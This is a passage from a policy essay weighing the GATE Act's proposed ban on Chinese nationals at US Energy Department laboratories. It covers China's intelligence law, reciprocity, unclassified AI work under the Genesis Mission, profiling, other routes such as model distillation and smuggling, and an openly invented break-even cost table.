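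For many Asian American scientists, the objection is also about how the government treats them, and it grew out of the China Initiative. Some of that program's defendants, such as Gang Chen, were American citizens, whom no version of the GATE Act would exclude. But their cases are a reason to expect that suspicion of China's government will spread to people merely because they have Chinese ancestry.

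Anna Puglisi takes the threat as seriously as Cotton does, but her proposals differ from those of both sides. She suggested a "pre-check" that would speed up approval for visiting researchers who accept published standards of conduct, and a national centre that would give laboratories and universities detailed information from public Chinese sources. The centre is the better idea, because someone who intends to break the standards can still agree to them, whereas a reviewer who reads Chinese can find a military affiliation that the applicant left out.

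### Does Chinese law make vetting futile?

Lee and Cotton made this argument to DOE in a June 2026 letter, published in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). They wrote that China's National Intelligence Law obliges all Chinese citizens to cooperate with Chinese intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. Vetting can find only existing ties, so it cannot clear anyone of this risk. For example, an apolitical physicist with a clean record could pass every check in March and receive a demand in June.

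Vetting can still be useful despite the limits this argument correctly identifies, because Chinese citizens differ in how likely they are to receive a demand from the Chinese government and how hard it would be to refuse. For example, a physicist who holds a state scholarship that requires a return to China and has a parent in a government ministry is probably more vulnerable to such pressure than one who has lived in Chicago for nine years and is waiting for a green card. DOE's questionnaire asks about these differences.

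Chinese officials also need a way to enforce a legal duty abroad. They cannot arrest someone in Illinois, so they have to rely on the person's relatives or career in China, or on money or threats. Senator James Risch said that China does "bad, bad things" to the families of people who give up their Chinese citizenship. If he is right, the danger depends more on having family in China than on citizenship, and would affect some American citizens too.

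The exemption for permanent residents fits poorly with this argument, because they are still Chinese citizens and, by the senators' reading, the law applies to them too. There are good reasons to exempt them, since most have built their lives in the United States and would lose a great deal by helping China. But those reasons concern a person's ties and likely behaviour, which are what vetting is meant to assess.

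The law is a much better reason for DOE to limit what people can access than to ignore their backgrounds. A scientist under pressure can hand over only what they know. If a chemist at Argonne works on a green topic and cannot open anyone else's files, Beijing would get results the chemist was going to publish anyway, and perhaps some useful practical knowledge.

### Equal access

Cotton asked the witnesses how many American scientists work at equivalent sites in China and Russia, but nobody gave a count. He suggested a betting line of 0.5, and Dabbar thought the real number might be lower. Richmond said she had toured Chinese laboratories in 2010 but did not know which ones because she could not read the signs.

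The imbalance is surely large, and Puglisi added that China has been closing off access to its data and academic papers. This is a strong reason to refuse tours to Chinese delegations, and to refuse exchanges in which only one side shows its equipment.

Reciprocity is a weaker reason to refuse to employ Chinese nationals than to limit their access to particular machines. A Chinese materials scientist who works for Oak Ridge spends the year on its research, and the laboratory keeps the results. Dismissing that scientist because Chinese institutes won't hire Americans would deprive the United States of the work, unless the threat of dismissal persuaded the institutes to start hiring them. Supporters of a ban haven't argued that it would. Access to machines would be easier to bargain over. For example, DOE could offer beam time to scientists from a Chinese institute only if that institute gave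 Americans time on its own equipment.

### Unclassified AI work

The senators who wrote in January were particularly worried that Chinese nationals with access to the Genesis Mission could "compromise" it. Ison's admission that unclassified work can be high risk supports their case. The distinction between secret and open research dates from a time when a government could usually tell which results mattered. A better way of training AI models, by contrast, may be useful for batteries, drug design and missile guidance, even if the scientist who discovers it is thinking only about batteries.

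However, the senators overstated the role of theft when they wrote in their letter that China is a serious competitor in AI "only because" of it. Chinese institutions employed 28 per cent of the leading authors at a major AI conference in 2022, which makes the claim hard to believe. If much of China's progress is its own, keeping its scientists out of American laboratories will slow it less than the senators expect.

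A ban at the laboratories would also not cover much of the Genesis work that universities lead. Dabbar told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources about an older case, in which DOE had funded a university project on electricity grid cybersecurity whose lead scientists were all Chinese nationals. DOE stopped the work when officials noticed. The GATE Act would not have prevented that grant.

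If officials instead decided that every model and dataset on the American Science Cloud was a laboratory's "technology", the GATE Act could exclude Chinese students at universities from ordinary Genesis projects, including those that will publish everything. Congress could avoid both results by specifying which parts of the platform the ban covers.

### Whom a nationality rule misses

When King asked Dabbar, "Who is Chinese?", Dabbar answered that DOE's orders refer to citizens. A rule based on citizenship is clear, but it would not have covered most of the suspects in the known nuclear cases, who were Americans with clearances.

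Heinrich thought the government was making this problem worse. He said that financial distress was probably the leading sign that someone is open to recruitment, and that DOE had just laid off 1,800 people, some with top clearances. Lee replied that DOE had laid off fewer than 700, including fewer than 50 at the NNSA, mostly in administrative and clerical jobs. Even if Lee's figures are right, a foreign service could be interested in an administrator who handled access records.

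Supporters reasonably reply that the risk of theft by insiders is no argument against a ban, since DOE can exclude some foreign nationals and still watch its own employees more closely. The weakness of a nationality rule becomes serious only if officials treat it as a substitute for monitoring employees, or if it takes up money and attention that would have done more good there.

The risk of profiling is harder to judge. The GATE Act does not mention ethnicity, and a clear rule about citizenship might leave less room for prejudice than a host's private suspicion of a visitor. Puglisi, who wants tighter security, also insisted that the government must protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity.

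The ban is more carefully worded than the statements of the politicians who support it. Lee's office announced the June letter under a headline about "Chinese Thieves", although the letter gives counts of visitors and employees and identifies no thefts. The January letter counted permanent residents as part of the danger, less than a year after Cotton had said that they were not the issue. Chinese-born Americans at the laboratories could reasonably wonder whether they will eventually be counted too.

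### Other routes to the same knowledge

A Chinese company may not need anyone inside a laboratory to obtain American AI. It can read published papers or use distillation, which means sending a strong model a very large number of questions and training a weaker model on the answers. Distillation requires accounts with an AI company, perhaps under false names, but no access to the model's weights. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed extracting a model's abilities in this way among the threats that counterintelligence officials should discuss with AI companies.

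China can also get access to chips through smugglers or by renting computing time in data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department restricted in November 2026. Technology can also leak from partner laboratories in allied countries. Dabbar said Chinese scientists had gone to a laboratory in Germany to try to obtain accelerator technology invented at an American one.

These routes weaken the case for a ban only where they provide the same knowledge as the laboratories. A company can distil a commercial chatbot, but the chatbot's answers will not reveal which furnace settings failed at Oak Ridge last winter, which someone who worked there might know. The laboratories are probably a minor source of general AI ability, so excluding Chinese nationals would do little to limit its spread, but they may be the only source of unpublished experimental know-how.

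Genesis could blur this distinction. If DOE trains a model on unpublished laboratory data and lets thousands of outside scientists query it, one of them could distil that model too. A nationality rule would remove some of those users, but limiting queries and checking them for unusual patterns would apply to all of them.

### A break-even example

A ban is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the research lost to it. All the numbers below are invented, and they do not account for whatever DOE's current controls achieve.

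| Invented input | Red topics | All other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers at the 17 laboratories | 50 | 1,950 |
| Chance that each causes a harmful leak in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Average harm from a leak | $100 million | $2 million |
| Share of the harm that a ban would prevent | 60% | 60% |
| Value of research lost per excluded researcher per year | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The harm prevented is the number of researchers multiplied by the chance of a leak, the harm from each leak, and the share of that harm a ban would prevent. The share is below 100 per cent because China would sometimes get the same information another way. For red topics this gives 50 × 1% × $100 million × 60%, or $30 million a year. For the other topics it gives $23.4 million.

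| Invented result, per year | Ban on red topics only | Ban on all topics |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $30 million | $53.4 million |
| Research lost | $10 million | $205 million |
| Balance | Gain of $20 million | Loss of $151.6 million |
| Chance of a leak at which the ban breaks even | 1 in 300 | About 1 in 26 |

Even the last figure overstates the case for the wider ban, because the benefit from red topics offsets part of the cost of covering other topics. Extending the ban from red topics to all others prevents another $23.4 million of harm but costs another $195 million. The extension breaks even only if about one researcher in 12 causes a harmful leak each year.

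Different assumptions reverse the result. If unclassified AI work has become so valuable that an average leak outside the red topics costs $20 million, and laboratories can replace people quickly enough to halve the research lost, extending the ban would prevent $234 million of harm at a cost of $97.5 million. But if China could get nearly everything by hacking, recruiting citizens and reading papers, so that a ban prevented only 10 per cent of the harm, even the ban on red topics would cost $10 million and prevent only $5 million of harm.

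Averages can also leave out rare disasters. If one leak in 1,000 from the other topics cost $10 billion, the average harm there would rise from $2 million to $12 million. Extending the ban would then prevent about $140 million in harm, still less than the ban costs. With two such leaks in 1,000, it would prevent about $257 million, more than the ban costs. Nobody can measure a frequency that low, so two senators could vote differently on the same evidence if one worries mainly about disasters and the other mainly about ordinary research.

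The two sides agree on the number of people but disagree about nearly every other row. Supporters rate the chance of a leak as high because of Chinese law, and the harm as high because of AI. Opponents think that most of the information would soon be public and that China has other ways to get it. They also expect a ban to deter applicants from other countries, a drawback that the example leaves out.

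DOE's contractors could use their hiring records to work out how much research would be lost under a ban, but no similar records show how likely a leak is, so the disagreement over leaks would be harder to settle.

DOE's existing review already provides some of the benefit of a ban on red topics, and perhaps most of it if under secretaries refuse nearly everyone. Lee and Cotton could fairly object that a ban limited to red topics comes too late if reviewers grade a project red only after a Chinese colleague has learned how it works. A wider ban would avoid that problem, but it would also exclude Chinese nationals from all the projects that stay green.
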